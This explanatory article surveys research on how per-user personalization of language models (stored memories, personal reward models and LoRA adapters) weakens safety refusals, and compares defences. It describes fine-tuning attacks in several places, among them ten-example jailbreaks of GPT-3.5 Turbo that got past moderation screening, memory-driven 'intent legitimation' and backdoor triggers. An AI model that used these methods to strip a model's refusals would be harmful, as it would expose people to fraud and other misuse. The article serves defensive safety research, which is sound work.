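# Preserving Safety Constraints When Language Models Are Adapted to Individual Users

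## Personal adaptation and the refusals it can weaken

Companies that run large language models increasingly adapt them to individual users. This per-user adaptation changes a model's behaviour for one person through stored text, a personal reward model or a small set of trained weights. Every user's version starts from the same base model, which the provider has already trained to refuse some requests, such as help with a fraud or instructions for a weapon. Limits of this kind, which should hold for every user regardless of their preferences, are called safety constraints. Because refusing is a behaviour, adaptation can change it along with the tone and length of the answers.

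In their survey *Personalization Meets Safety*, Luo, Han and colleagues (2026) found that reviews of personalization tend to overlook safety, while most safety studies use models without personalization.

### What a refusal is

A refusal is a response that declines a request, usually with a short apology and sometimes a reason. Like any other text the model generates, a refusal appears because training made those words the most likely reply, and different training can make other words more likely.

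During pretraining, a model learns to predict vast amounts of text and acquires knowledge of harmful subjects in the process. In safety training, the developer then shows the model harmful requests paired with refusals and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the refusals more probable. Often a further stage of training rewards the responses that human raters prefer. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a small version of safety training on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with eight billion weights. As released, the model answered 6.2% of a set of harmful test requests. After training on roughly 10,000 harmful prompts, each paired with a refusal written by GPT-4o, it answered none.

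That percentage is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. A judge, usually another language model, decides which responses count as answers. Some studies instead report a harmfulness score, which is a judge's rating of how harmful each response is. The rating scale differs from study to study. Both measures are hard to interpret without knowing which test set and judge were used.

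### Text in the prompt

The simplest way to personalize a model is to leave its weights unchanged and add stored text about the user to the prompt, before the request. This text can be custom instructions written by the user, a persona describing a person or character, or memories the system extracted from earlier conversations. Luo and colleagues write this as y = LLM(x, U, M), where x is the request, U a compact description of the user, M the stored memories and y the response. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) treats persistent memory as a safety-critical component because it is now central to personalized assistants.

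Marta, an imaginary user, works nights, has little money, and likes short answers without lectures. She asks her assistant how to word an insurance claim for water damage that never happened. The base model would refuse. But the assistant's memory holds accurate notes about her overdue bills and leaking flat, and the system adds them to the prompt because they seem relevant. The notes make the request look less like fraud and more like a tenant's routine paperwork.

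In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) call this effect intent legitimation. They measured it by giving the same harmful requests to five models, with and without three harmless memories in the prompt, using five memory systems. GPT-4o's attack success rate rose from 14.5% to between 24.5% and 29.3%, depending on the memory system. DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 9.0% to 30.9% in its worst case, while GPT-4o-mini's started at 23.1% and reached at most 29.7%. When they added conversations on a single theme, such as financial trouble or loneliness, attack success rose mainly for harmful requests that matched the theme. This closely matches Marta's situation, although the life histories in the experiment came from simulated dialogues rather than real users' records.

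Personal context can also make a model safer. Luo and colleagues cite an evaluation across seven sensitive domains in which information about the user raised safety scores by 43.2%. The same advice on a medicine's dose may suit one reader and endanger another, and a model cannot tell which without knowing something about them. Removing all personal text would therefore lose this safety benefit. A provider can instead keep the text but give it less authority than the provider's own rules.

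### A personal reward model

A reward model takes a request and a response and returns a number that predicts how much people would like the response. The usual kind pools the ratings of many raters. A personal reward model predicts the taste of one user, and the provider can use it to train that user's version of the model. In the survey's notation, training looks for the weights θ_u that maximize the average of

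r_u(x, y) − β log [ π_θu(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

Here r_u is how much user u is predicted to like a response, π_θu(y | x) is the probability that the adapted model gives response y to request x, and π_ref is the same probability under a reference model, typically the base model. The second term penalizes moving away from the reference, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over responses, the log ratio is the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

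This formula has no term for harm. The penalty protects refusals only in the way it protects every other behavior of the base model, including those that personalization is supposed to change. Marta has spent months giving low ratings to answers full of caveats. Her reward model's training data probably included no requests for help with fraud, but the model has learned to give hedged answers low scores, and it may do the same to refusals because they resemble extreme hedging.

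The provider can also draw several responses from the base model and return the one the reward model predicts the user will like most. This can weaken refusals even without changing the weights. Suppose the base model refuses Marta's request 95% of the time, the provider draws 16 independent responses, and her reward model prefers any answer to any refusal. The chance that at least one of the 16 is an answer is 1 − 0.95^16, so the failure rate rises from 5% to about 56%.

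That calculation uses invented numbers, and few measurements are available here. Luo and colleagues classify the known attacks and defences on this route by type and mark several combinations as relatively underexplored, including all those involving preferences that change over time.

### A personal adapter

The third route changes the weights, and doing so in full for each person would mean storing a complete copy of the model per user. An adapter avoids that: it is a small set of trained weights added to a frozen model. The usual kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced for adapting one model to many tasks. For a weight matrix W in some layer, LoRA uses

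W_new = W + AB^T

If W has d rows and k columns, then A has d rows and r columns, and B has k rows and r columns, so the product AB^T has the same shape as W. The number r is the rank, and it is small. Training adjusts A and B and never touches W. (The original paper writes the product as BA and multiplies it by a constant, but the idea is the same.)

*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives 4,096 as a typical width for a weight matrix and uses rank 8. A square matrix of that width holds 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights, while LoRA's two thin matrices together hold 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or about 0.4% as many. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues estimated that a hundred adapted versions would take about 354 gigabytes with LoRA, compared with 35 terabytes as full copies.

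One of the two matrices starts at zero, so before training the adapted model is identical to the base model and refuses the same requests. Any loss of refusals therefore happens while the adapter learns from the user's data. The change is small, but AB^T acts on every input that passes through the layer, including harmful requests unrelated to the training data.

*Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024) proposed giving each person an adapter trained on that person's history. *PLUME* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the provider first trains one shared adapter on everybody's data, then adds a personal one, so a user's weights are the base weights W plus a shared update and a personal update. Li, Zhou and colleagues note that one person's writing is usually scarce, which makes a full personal LoRA prone to overfitting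 its few examples. Their own design trains a small square matrix inside the shared adapter, with a few extra weights per user, and cuts the per-user weights by over 95%. They tested it on tasks such as writing headlines and product reviews, and scored how far the output overlapped with what the user had actually written, which does not measure refusals.

Marta's adapter would learn from a few hundred of her emails and notes. None is harmful, and hardly any show someone declining a request.

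### How harmless data weakens refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) were the first to show that training on harmless data could make a model less safe, which was a surprise at the time. They trained two models for a single pass through Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. Then they gave each model 330 harmful requests in 11 categories and had GPT-4 score the responses from 1 to 5. The share of responses with the worst score, 5, rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. Training on Dolly, a second harmless dataset, led to smaller rises in both models. Qi and colleagues suggested that a model may forget its safety training as it learns something else, or that training for helpfulness may conflict with training for harmlessness.

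Guo, Chen and colleagues have since produced a much larger effect from much less data. Fine-tuning all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for five passes over 100 Alpaca examples raised the attack success rate from 6.2% to 75.4%. They suggest that safety training mostly teaches a model to connect its existing internal recognition of harmful requests to a refusal, late in the computation. In their account, training on harmless data disrupts this connection but leaves the recognition intact.

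The evidence for this is fairly direct. Researchers ran a safety-trained model and its damaged version on the same harmful prompts, then copied the final layer's internal state at the first generated token from the safety-trained model into the damaged one. This restored 96.9% of the lost preference for refusal words over compliant ones. Forcing a damaged model to begin with an apology also cut attack success from 59.6% to 2.1% in one version, but only from 85.7% to 34.9% in another.

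A rival explanation is that a few unusual training examples do most of the harm because they conflict directly with the safety training. If so, a provider could screen them out. Selecting the 100 examples that conflicted least reduced the damage in most comparisons, but attack success still exceeded 52% every time.

Marta's provider should worry less than the 75.4% suggests. The training run behind that figure damaged the whole model, whose score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. The LoRA results are the relevant ones for a personal adapter. With LoRA and the same 100 examples, MMLU barely changed and attack success was 2.4%, lower than before training. With 5,000 examples, however, attack success reached 44.8% on the Llama model, though only 9.1% on Qwen2.5-7B, a comparable model from Alibaba. Starting from a safer model helped only some of the time. The Llama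 version trained on 10,000 refusals began at 0% attack success. After LoRA training, it reached 11.0% with 100 examples, worse than the released model's 2.4%, and 31.2% with 5,000, better than the released model's 44.8%.

Other LoRA experiments differ on how much safety is lost. *RefusalGuard* (2026), which proposes its own defence, reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost substantial safety after LoRA training on school maths problems, though less than after training on harmful data. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, included the same model and maths dataset in a wider comparison. They found that harmfulness generally rose in the first pass or two through the training data and then fell, and that their two eight-billion-weight models ended about as harmful as they had started. They also found that a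 judge systematically misscored a model trained on multiple-choice questions. The model had begun to answer harmful requests with a single letter, and the judge marked many of those letters as unsafe. Similar scoring errors may explain some of the safety loss reported in the literature, but it is hard to see how they could explain the GPT-3.5 result, where the training data were ordinary written answers.

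All of these experiments are limited because they train one model on one dataset, which many people contributed to or which someone assembled for a task. Few studies train many personal adapters, and fewer still test each one for refusals. One person's emails are narrower and more repetitive than Alpaca, and nobody has shown whether training on them weakens refusals more or less. An average across adapters would not be enough, since a provider with a million adapters needs to know about the worst thousand. Luo and colleagues add that researchers study the personalization techniques in isolation, whereas a real assistant may well give Marta memories, a reward model and an adapter together.

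### Three kinds of user

Marta is an ordinary user, meaning someone who wants personalization and has no wish to weaken safety. She still counts as one despite her one bad request, because she has not tried to change how the model responds to such requests. The provider holds the weights and decides what enters the prompt, how much the personal reward counts, which data and settings go into training, whether to release the adapted model, and whether to filter its output. It can also restore the base model by deleting her adapter. The danger is that personalization accidentally weakens the model's refusals and no one notices.

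A determined user tries to weaken refusals through the preferences, memories, prompts or training data they supply. The provider keeps the same controls, but the inputs are now hostile. Qi and colleagues tested this kind of attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which trains the model on data the customer uploads and gives the customer access to the result but not to the weights. Ten openly harmful examples, costing under $0.20, raised the share of worst-scoring responses from 1.8% to 88.8%. They then wrote ten examples with no harmful content that trained the model to adopt the identity of an absolutely obedient agent. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of them, and the share reached 87.3%. Screening the training data is therefore a weak defence against a user who knows about the screening.

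A weight holder, such as anyone who downloads an open model like Llama, controls all further training and use of their copy. They can skip the provider's safety examples, change the training settings, ignore the release check and switch off the output filter. The provider can rely only on the safeguards it built into the model before handing it over.

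## Hardening the shared model before anyone adapts it

Before any user's data arrives, a provider can change the base model's safety training so that later training does less damage to the model's safety. This also suits a provider that keeps the weights, because it does the extra computation only once. Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) found in *Vaccine* that their method increased the time for each safety-training step on a seven-billion-weight Llama 2 from 0.37 to 0.73 seconds. Any method that adds work to every user's training run seems likely to need much more computation in total.

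Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, sorted fifteen such defences by the loss each one minimizes and found four templates. A loss is a number that is high when the model predicts the desired text badly, and training lowers it. Every template starts from the loss of ordinary safety training,

L_align(θ) = L_s(θ) + L_c(θ)

where θ stands for the model's weights, L_s is high when the model fails to refuse harmful requests, and L_c is high when it does badly on ordinary tasks. A further quantity, L_h, is the loss on harmful answers. An attacker wants to bring L_h down while keeping L_c low, since a harmful model that can no longer write a coherent paragraph is of little use.

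### Stability under small changes

One template trains the model to keep refusing while something disturbs it:

L(θ) = max over δ in Δ of L_align(θ + δ) + λ L_c(θ)

Here δ is a disturbance, Δ is the set of disturbances the defender plans for, and λ sets how much ordinary ability counts. Training searches for the disturbance that does the most damage and adjusts the weights so that the model behaves well despite it.

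Vaccine disturbs the activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next, during training because adapting the model later will also shift them. For an input x, a LoRA adapter changes a layer's output from Wx to Wx + AB^T x, so the next layer receives its usual input plus a new term. Vaccine uses a first pass through the model to find the direction in which shifting the activations raises the loss fastest, then a second pass to train the model with the activations shifted in that direction by a total distance ρ.

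Vaccine reduced attack success modestly. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on 1,000 examples, 90% from a film-review task and 10% harmful, attack success was 48.2% with Vaccine and 55.2% with ordinary safety training. With no harmful examples, the rates were 42.4% and 48.6%, so the models the researchers had safety-trained themselves were far less safe than the released Llama models in the previous section. Raising ρ from 0.01 to 10 cut attack success from 54.4% to 44.2%, but accuracy on the film reviews fell from 94.4% to 89.0%.

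Two methods related to Vaccine work on the weights. VAA runs a trial harmful fine-tuning to see which safety examples the model forgets, then perturbs the weights during safety training and emphasizes whichever group of examples the model handles worse. LoX needs no extra training. It amplifies the strongest directions of the alignment matrix, which for one layer is the safety-trained model's weights minus the pretrained model's weights.

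### Removing harmful information

Another template tries to leave an attacker with little to recover:

L(θ) = L_align(θ) − β L_h(θ) + α R(θ)

Because of the minus sign, training raises the loss on harmful text. R is high when the activations on that text still have usable structure, and α and β are weighting coefficients.

The main example is RepNoise, which Rosati, Wehner and colleagues introduced in *Representation Noising* (2024). They found that raising the model's loss on harmful text does little by itself, because it mostly changes the last layers and an attacker can soon reverse it. RepNoise therefore also drives the activations on harmful text towards random noise, layer by layer. They attacked Llama-2-7b-chat by fine-tuning it on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples at three learning rates, then used a classifier to score the harmfulness of its responses from 0 to 1. The undefended model's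 score rose from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74, whereas the RepNoise model's never exceeded 0.13. The defence failed completely when they kept the first ten layers frozen while building it, which supports their claim that it has to reach deep into the model.

RepNoise hardly changed the model's scores on standard ability tests, and the model still learned harmless tasks as well as before. But Rosati and colleagues report that RepNoise can fail when fine-tuning uses higher learning rates, more data, or harmful examples from a different collection than the defender's. The last of these is the most worrying, because a determined user won't choose examples to match the provider's dataset.

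### Simulating the attack

A defender can also carry out a small attack during safety training and penalize what comes of it:

L(θ) = L_align(θ) + λ R(θ′), where θ′ = SimAttack(θ)

Here θ′ is the model after the simulated attack. For Booster, which Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, proposed for hosted fine-tuning, the attack is a single step of length s towards lower harmful loss, and the penalty is the amount by which that step succeeds:

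R = L_h(θ) − L_h(θ − s ∇L_h / ‖∇L_h‖)

The harmful loss rises fastest in the direction of its gradient ∇L_h, so a short step of length s in the opposite direction lowers the loss by about s‖∇L_h‖. Booster thus flattens the harmful loss around the released weights, so training on harmful data lowers it only slowly at first.

Huang and colleagues report that average attack success was up to 17.26% lower with their method than with Vaccine, and up to 20.08% lower than with RepNoise. These results seem inconsistent with the RepNoise experiments, in which RepNoise beat Vaccine by a wide margin. Each team's method did best in that team's own comparison, so the rankings deserve little trust.

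*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presents TAR, which simulates many fine-tuning steps and applies its penalty at points along the way. The paper claimed that TAR was the first method to survive the rigorous attacks used in its tests. Zloczower and colleagues cite a later evaluation of TAR and RepNoise in which small changes, such as a new random seed or a different training program, overturned conclusions from the original tests.

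### Tying harm to loss of ability

The remaining template lets the attacker succeed and spoils the prize:

L(θ) = L_align(θ) + L_couple(θ)

L_couple links progress on harmful data to damage elsewhere. SEAM does this by making the gradients of the harmful-data loss L_h and the ordinary loss L_c point in opposite directions. A training step of size η against ∇L_h changes L_c by roughly −η ∇L_h · ∇L_c, which is positive when the gradients oppose each other, so the model gets worse at everything else as it learns to be harmful. SDD, a simpler method of the same kind, trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent text about something unrelated. CTRAP also links the two, but it simulates an attack by taking one harmful training step and trains the model to print a fixed error message in ordinary conversation after that step.

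Such a collapse would also help a provider that hosts the adapted models, because a collapsed model is easier to notice than one that has only lost its refusals. Huang, Hu and Liu found that harmful training data barely affected accuracy on the user's own task, so an adapted model can lose its refusals while appearing to work perfectly.

### What continued training did to six defences

Zloczower and colleagues built six of these defences (Vaccine, VAA, Booster, CTRAP, SDD and SAM-unlearning) into each of four models: Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B-β. They attacked every defended model at three learning rates (72 runs) and attacked the undefended models in the same way. The attack was plain LoRA training on 9,000 harmful requests with harmful answers, for three passes through the data (3,375 steps). At 21 points during training, they gave the model 1,000 new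 harmful requests, and the StrongREJECT judge scored each response from 0 to 1 by how useful it would be for the harmful purpose. They also tracked capability with 600 multiple-choice questions.

Harmfulness rose in all 72 runs, by between 0.022 and 0.520, with a mean rise of 0.372. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one at 0.528, so the defences no longer made any practical difference. At the same learning rate, Llama 2 defended with Vaccine rose from 0.013 to 0.393 in harmfulness, while its capability score rose from 0.451 to 0.537.

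VAA on Zephyr was the exception, with harmfulness never passing 0.069 at any learning rate. However, the defence had already lowered capability to 0.425 before the attack, compared with 0.664 for the undefended Zephyr, and capability finished at 0.378 at the highest learning rate. VAA did not repeat this success elsewhere. On Qwen3 at the highest rate, harmfulness climbed to 0.363 and then fell back to 0.241, while capability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255. That is about the score expected from guessing on four-option questions, so the model would be of little use to an attacker. CTRAP on Zephyr also lost capability, from 0.574 to 0.501, but harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521, so the collapse that CTRAP is meant to cause was too mild to stop the attack.

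Each run used a single random seed, and all the attacks used one dataset. Zloczower and colleagues did not test RepNoise, TAR, SEAM or LoX, so they have no results for the template that removes harmful information. Still, a result of 72 out of 72 is hard to attribute to the choice of seeds, and the attack was very simple.

Zloczower and colleagues' explanation is that the defender has to move first. Every template assumes some limit on the attack, such as a largest disturbance or a number of simulated steps, and the defender fixes that limit before release. The attacker then receives the weights and decides how long to train. If the provider hardens the model against 100 steps, the attacker can take 1,000. If the provider simulated 1,000 steps, the attacker could still train for longer. The provider would also need far more compute than the attacker, because a defence like TAR runs its simulated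 attack repeatedly during safety training.

Rosati and colleagues had already accepted much of this. They count a defence as viable if breaking it takes more training steps than the attacker has the compute to run. This attack needs little compute. Huang, Hu and Liu measured 0.37 seconds per step for ordinary LoRA training on one A100 (a data-centre graphics processor). At that speed, the attack's 3,375 steps would take about 21 minutes, or somewhat longer because it uses larger batches.

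### When the provider sets the training budget

All of this applies directly to people who hold the model's weights. In hosted personalization, where the provider runs the training, a user cannot respond to a defence by training for longer. The provider can also limit how far the model drifts from the base model during training, a step a weight holder would skip. A defence that only delays the damage may be enough if the provider stops training before the damage occurs.

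The early experiments give this some support. In the RepNoise comparison, 1,000 harmful examples at the lowest learning rate brought a Vaccine model to 0.28, against 0.47 for the undefended model. With 10,000 examples the scores were 0.73 and 0.74, and doubling the learning rate removed nearly all of the benefit even at 1,000. Huang, Hu and Liu varied the amount of data with 5% of it harmful:

| Training examples | Attack success, ordinary safety training | Attack success, Vaccine |
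|---|---|---|
| 500 | 49.6% | 41.4% |
| 1,000 | 52.8% | 42.8% |
| 2,500 | 61.4% | 55.4% |

A provider that skipped Vaccine and allowed only 500 examples would have done better than one that used Vaccine and allowed 2,500. Using Vaccine with the 500-example limit worked best.

These results don't establish a safe cap on training. In most of the 72 runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, over the same stretch of training as in the undefended model, so a cap low enough to protect the defended model might protect the undefended one nearly as well. The earliest measurements may also understate the strength of short attacks, because they come from a warm-up period when the learning rate was still climbing. A determined user may need very little training, and the ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo would fit under almost any cap. Personalization also tends to continue over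 time. If each month's training starts from the previous month's adapter, the provider has to cap the total across months or start again from the base model each time.

The 72 runs provide little evidence about an ordinary user like Marta, whose emails contain nothing harmful. Most of these defences specifically resist movement towards harmful answers, and harmless data may weaken refusals in some other way. Vaccine trains against the worst disturbance in any direction, which seems to suit her case better, and its gain of about six points on clean film reviews is at least relevant evidence. Rosati and colleagues found that harmless training on five text-generation tasks did not make the RepNoise model more harmful, but after one of those tasks a standard attack raised its harmfulness to 0.27, compared with 0.08 without the harmless training. A personal adapter might therefore weaken the hardening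 without any visible change in the model's refusals.

### When the user's data resembles the safety data

How well the base model holds up also depends on how similar its safety data is to the user's data. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* by building their own safety-trained versions of Llama-2-7B from a pool of about 7,700 harmful requests paired with refusals. For each fine-tuning dataset, they picked either the 5,000 refusal examples most similar to it or the 5,000 least similar, judging similarity by the model's internal representation of each example. They then fine-tuned the resulting models as usual.

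Refusals were more fragile when the safety data resembled the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, attack success was 44.7% for the high-similarity model and 39.7% for the low-similarity one. Mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data lowered these rates to 27.7% and 17.3%. Hsiung and colleagues suspect that refusals learned from a narrow range of examples are easy to overwrite with more examples of the same sort. A revised version of *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* reports the same tendency in Gemma 2 and a small Qwen3 model. The pattern has exceptions, including one test with openly harmful data in which the low-similarity model did slightly worse. The amount of safety data mattered more than its similarity. Attack success after fine-tuning on Alpaca was only 32.3% for a model trained on the whole pool of safety data.

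In a related experiment, Hsiung and colleagues grouped the Alpaca examples by similarity and fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on 100 from a single group, all of them harmless requests for lists. Attack success was 56.3%, compared with 40.7% after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples chosen for their resemblance to harmful data. This experiment is closer to personal data because one person's emails are narrow in much the same way, but they did not report results for 100 random examples, so it does not isolate the effect of narrowness.

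The revised version suggests that a provider keep several safety-trained models and, for each user, adapt the one whose safety data least resembles the user's data. The provider would lose the convenience of a single base model. The method would also work best if the safety data stayed secret, because a determined user with a copy could choose harmless-looking examples to match it.

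## Mixing safety examples into a user's training data

Hardening happens before any user's data arrives, but a provider that trains the adapters itself can also keep teaching refusals during personalization. It collects harmful requests, writes a refusal for each, and trains on these pairs together with the user's own examples. This helped somewhat in Hsiung and colleagues' Alpaca runs.

### What the mixing weight does

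Suppose the user supplies N examples and the provider adds M safety examples. If L_user is the average loss on the user's examples and L_safe the average loss on the refusals, training minimizes

L(θ) = (1 − λ) L_user(θ) + λ L_safe(θ)

where λ, the mixing weight, lies between 0 and 1. At 0 this is ordinary personalization, and at 1 the model learns nothing but refusals. A provider that simply pools the two sets has chosen λ = M / (N + M), the safety share of the data.

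Each training step follows the combined gradient, (1 − λ)∇L_user + λ∇L_safe. A base model that already refuses has a low L_safe and therefore a small ∇L_safe, so the safety examples have little effect at first. Once the personal data makes refusals less likely, L_safe rises and its gradient, scaled by λ, counteracts the change. This works best if the refusals in the safety examples are worded like the base model's own, because otherwise the early steps teach the model different wording.

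The number of safety examples is only a rough measure of their weight in training. The usual loss, as given in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), adds up over every token (a word or piece of a word) in the response, so a 200-token email counts four times as much as a 50-token refusal. The provider can also set the weight separately from the choice of examples. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) uses one parameter for the proportion of candidate examples to keep and another for how strongly the resulting safety set influences training.

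### How much safety data is enough

Plain mixing goes back to Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), who added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 from Alpaca in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. They trained LoRA adapters on pretrained models that had not learned to refuse, so the experiment did not test whether mixing preserves existing refusals. When the training data contained no safety examples, they read 50 responses to malicious instructions and found 44 unsafe. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples, or 2.4% to 4.8% of the mixture, made the responses much less harmful and hardly changed scores on ordinary benchmarks. Safety examples phrased as questions gave less protection against harmful requests phrased as instructions.

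Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026), in *You Snooze, You Lose*, report an even larger effect for adapters trained on professional subjects such as medicine and law. Across seven pretrained models, attack success averaged 69.8% without safety data and 1.4% with it. They also note that someone who downloads a finished adapter, and has neither the original data nor a safety set, cannot use mixing. A personalization provider normally has both, but it starts from a model that already refuses harmful requests. These two studies measure how well mixing teaches refusals, which may differ from how well it preserves them.

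Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, come closer to the personal case. They used mixing as a comparison for their own method, which corrects the adapter after training, and started from the safety-trained Llama-2-7B-Chat. Every run had the same number of safety examples, ten, however large the user's dataset was:

| User's data | Safety share | Attack success without mixing | With mixing |
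|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 9.1% | 95.76% | 1.21% |
| 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples | 0.9% | 45.45% | 10.30% |
| About 49,900 harmless Alpaca examples | 0.02% | 86.67% | 80% |

So the poor Alpaca result is weak evidence about mixing in a reasonable share of safety examples. To match the 9.1% share of the first run, Hsu and colleagues would have needed almost 5,000 safety examples. The three runs also don't isolate the effect of the share, because the user's data changed too. The Alpaca percentages overstate the harm, since every response without a stock refusal phrase counts as a successful attack. GPT-4 gave the responses an average harmfulness score of only 2.25 without mixing and 2.04 with it, on a scale from 1 to 5.

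The 1.21% figure needs more caution. Wang, Li and colleagues ran nearly the same test in *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment* (2024), with the same model, 100 harmful examples and 11 safety examples. Plain mixing left attack success at 34.91% when they trained all the weights and at 40.36% with LoRA. The two teams used different safety examples and different training settings, and either might explain the gap. A provider can't assume that a share of safety examples that worked in one experiment will work in its own system.

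### Tying refusals to a secret prompt

Wang and colleagues proposed Backdoor Enhanced Alignment to make a small number of safety examples more effective. In a backdoor attack, someone slips a few examples containing an odd trigger phrase into a model's training data, and the model later misbehaves whenever the trigger appears. Backdoor Enhanced Alignment uses the same mechanism to produce refusals. The provider puts a secret string of 150 random tokens in front of every safety example, leaves the user's examples unchanged, and trains on both. When the adapted model is in use, the provider adds the string to every prompt.

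With the 11 safety examples, this method lowered attack success to 3.64% on Llama-2-7B-Chat. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate was 14.91%, compared with 60.00% for plain mixing. Two further tests on the Llama model show that most of the reduction comes from the learned association. Leaving the string out at use raised attack success from 3.64% to 26.18%, while adding it to a model trained with plain mixing lowered the rate only from 34.91% to 33.09%.

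For personalization, the risk is that the model might learn the user's style only for prompts without the string, and lose it when the provider adds the string. Wang and colleagues found little sign of this on two ordinary tasks. In one, they trained on 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples. The score for overlap with reference summaries was 0.46, compared with 0.48 without any defence and 0.26 before training. Attack success was 10.55%, compared with 22.55% for plain mixing and 72.00% for no defence. However, summarizing dialogue is very different from writing in one person's voice, so the result may not hold for personalization.

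Hsu and colleagues also tested the secret prompt and found that it did worse than plain mixing on all three datasets, with attack success rates of 7.58%, 14.55% and 83.33%. Their ranking is more credible because they had no stake in either method, but they may have tuned the secret-prompt version less carefully than its inventors did.

### Adding a safety prompt only after training

A provider can also try to preserve safety without safety examples, by changing the prompt between training and use. Common practice is to keep the prompt the same. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) instead trained without the standard Llama 2 safety prompt, a short instruction to be helpful while staying safe, and added it only when the model was in use.

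Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and tested it on 400 direct harmful requests, counting an attack as successful only if GPT-4 scored the response 5 out of 5 for harmfulness. Attacks succeeded 18.08% of the time when the safety prompt was used in both training and testing, and 1.08% when it was used only in testing. Leaving the prompt out of training lowered maths accuracy from 33.51% to 30.00%. Training with the safety prompt apparently teaches the model to answer maths questions when the prompt is present, which weakens the prompt's association with refusing. Lyu and colleagues say they don't yet understand why leaving it out of training works so well.

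In the same experiments, plain mixing worked less well against harmful requests that differed from the safety examples. When Lyu and colleagues added 2,483 safety examples to the maths data, attack success on direct requests fell to between 0.25% and 2.50%, even when they used the same prompt in training and testing. Most of those examples were single-sentence commands, much like the test requests. The researchers then wrote 100 requests that began as maths problems and ended by asking for something harmful. On these, attack success was 14% for the model trained on mixed data with a minimal prompt, and 12% for the one with the safety prompt in both training and testing. When they added the safety prompt only after training, attack success was 5% without safety examples and 4% with them.

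Marta's request about the water damage poses the same difficulty, because it would look more like the emails her adapter learned from than a one-line request for help with fraud. Adding a safety prompt after training would take her provider almost no effort and wouldn't dilute her data. But Lyu and colleagues trained only on harmless data, so their results don't show whether the prompt would still work after training on data chosen to defeat it.

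### Changing the conversations themselves

Personalizing a model's tone can weaken its refusals. Many users want a warmer assistant, but a model that learns warmth from sympathetic conversations also learns to go along with whatever the other person says. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, tried to teach warmth without this compliance. They used GPT-4o to rewrite the training conversations so that the user's messages were blunt and sceptical, as a person low in agreeableness might write them, and the assistant's replies were warm and calming. The rewritten conversations show an assistant staying kind without giving way. They compared this method with ordinary warmth training, which rewrites only the assistant's replies.

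Attack success on 300 harmful requests was as follows:

| Model | Before training | Ordinary warmth | Blunt user only | Blunt user, calming assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 38.00% | 51.67% | 18.00% | 42.33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.67% | 56.33% | 22.33% | 27.67% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.33% | 49.00% | 35.67% | 41.33% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 60.67% | 36.00% | 32.33% | 26.67% |

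The full method beat ordinary warmth training on all four models, but only the Llama difference was statistically significant in the paper's corrected test, and that model refused almost nothing to begin with. Rewriting only the user's side was safer on three of the four models but lost much of the warmth. In Cheung and Yang's own figures, Qwen's rate of harmful responses on a second set of attacks was 37.74% after the full method and 32.08% after ordinary warmth training, which contradicts their claim that the full method improved both of their safety measures on every model.

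The scoring may also overstate how well the method works. It counts stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" as refusals, and training on calming replies could simply make apologies more common. The gains also may not have come from tone alone, because the rewriting prompt instructed GPT-4o to refuse harmful requests where necessary. Still, a provider that offers a "warm" setting to everyone could use this kind of data for it. The data would not suit an adapter meant to learn Marta's own writing, because the rewriting replaces the text that is personal to her.

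### Choosing the examples

Safety examples take up room in the training mixture, so several recent papers try to use fewer. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that 700 selected examples made reasoning models about as safe as a full set of 40,000. With just 11 safety examples, attack success in Wang and colleagues' secret-prompt experiments depended heavily on how the examples were chosen. It was 3.64% with one request from each category of harm, 7.64% with a random choice and 20.73% with requests generated by a language model. *DataRx* (2026), which proposes its own selection method, cites a study in which plain refusals of harmful instructions were the most useful of four types of safety example.

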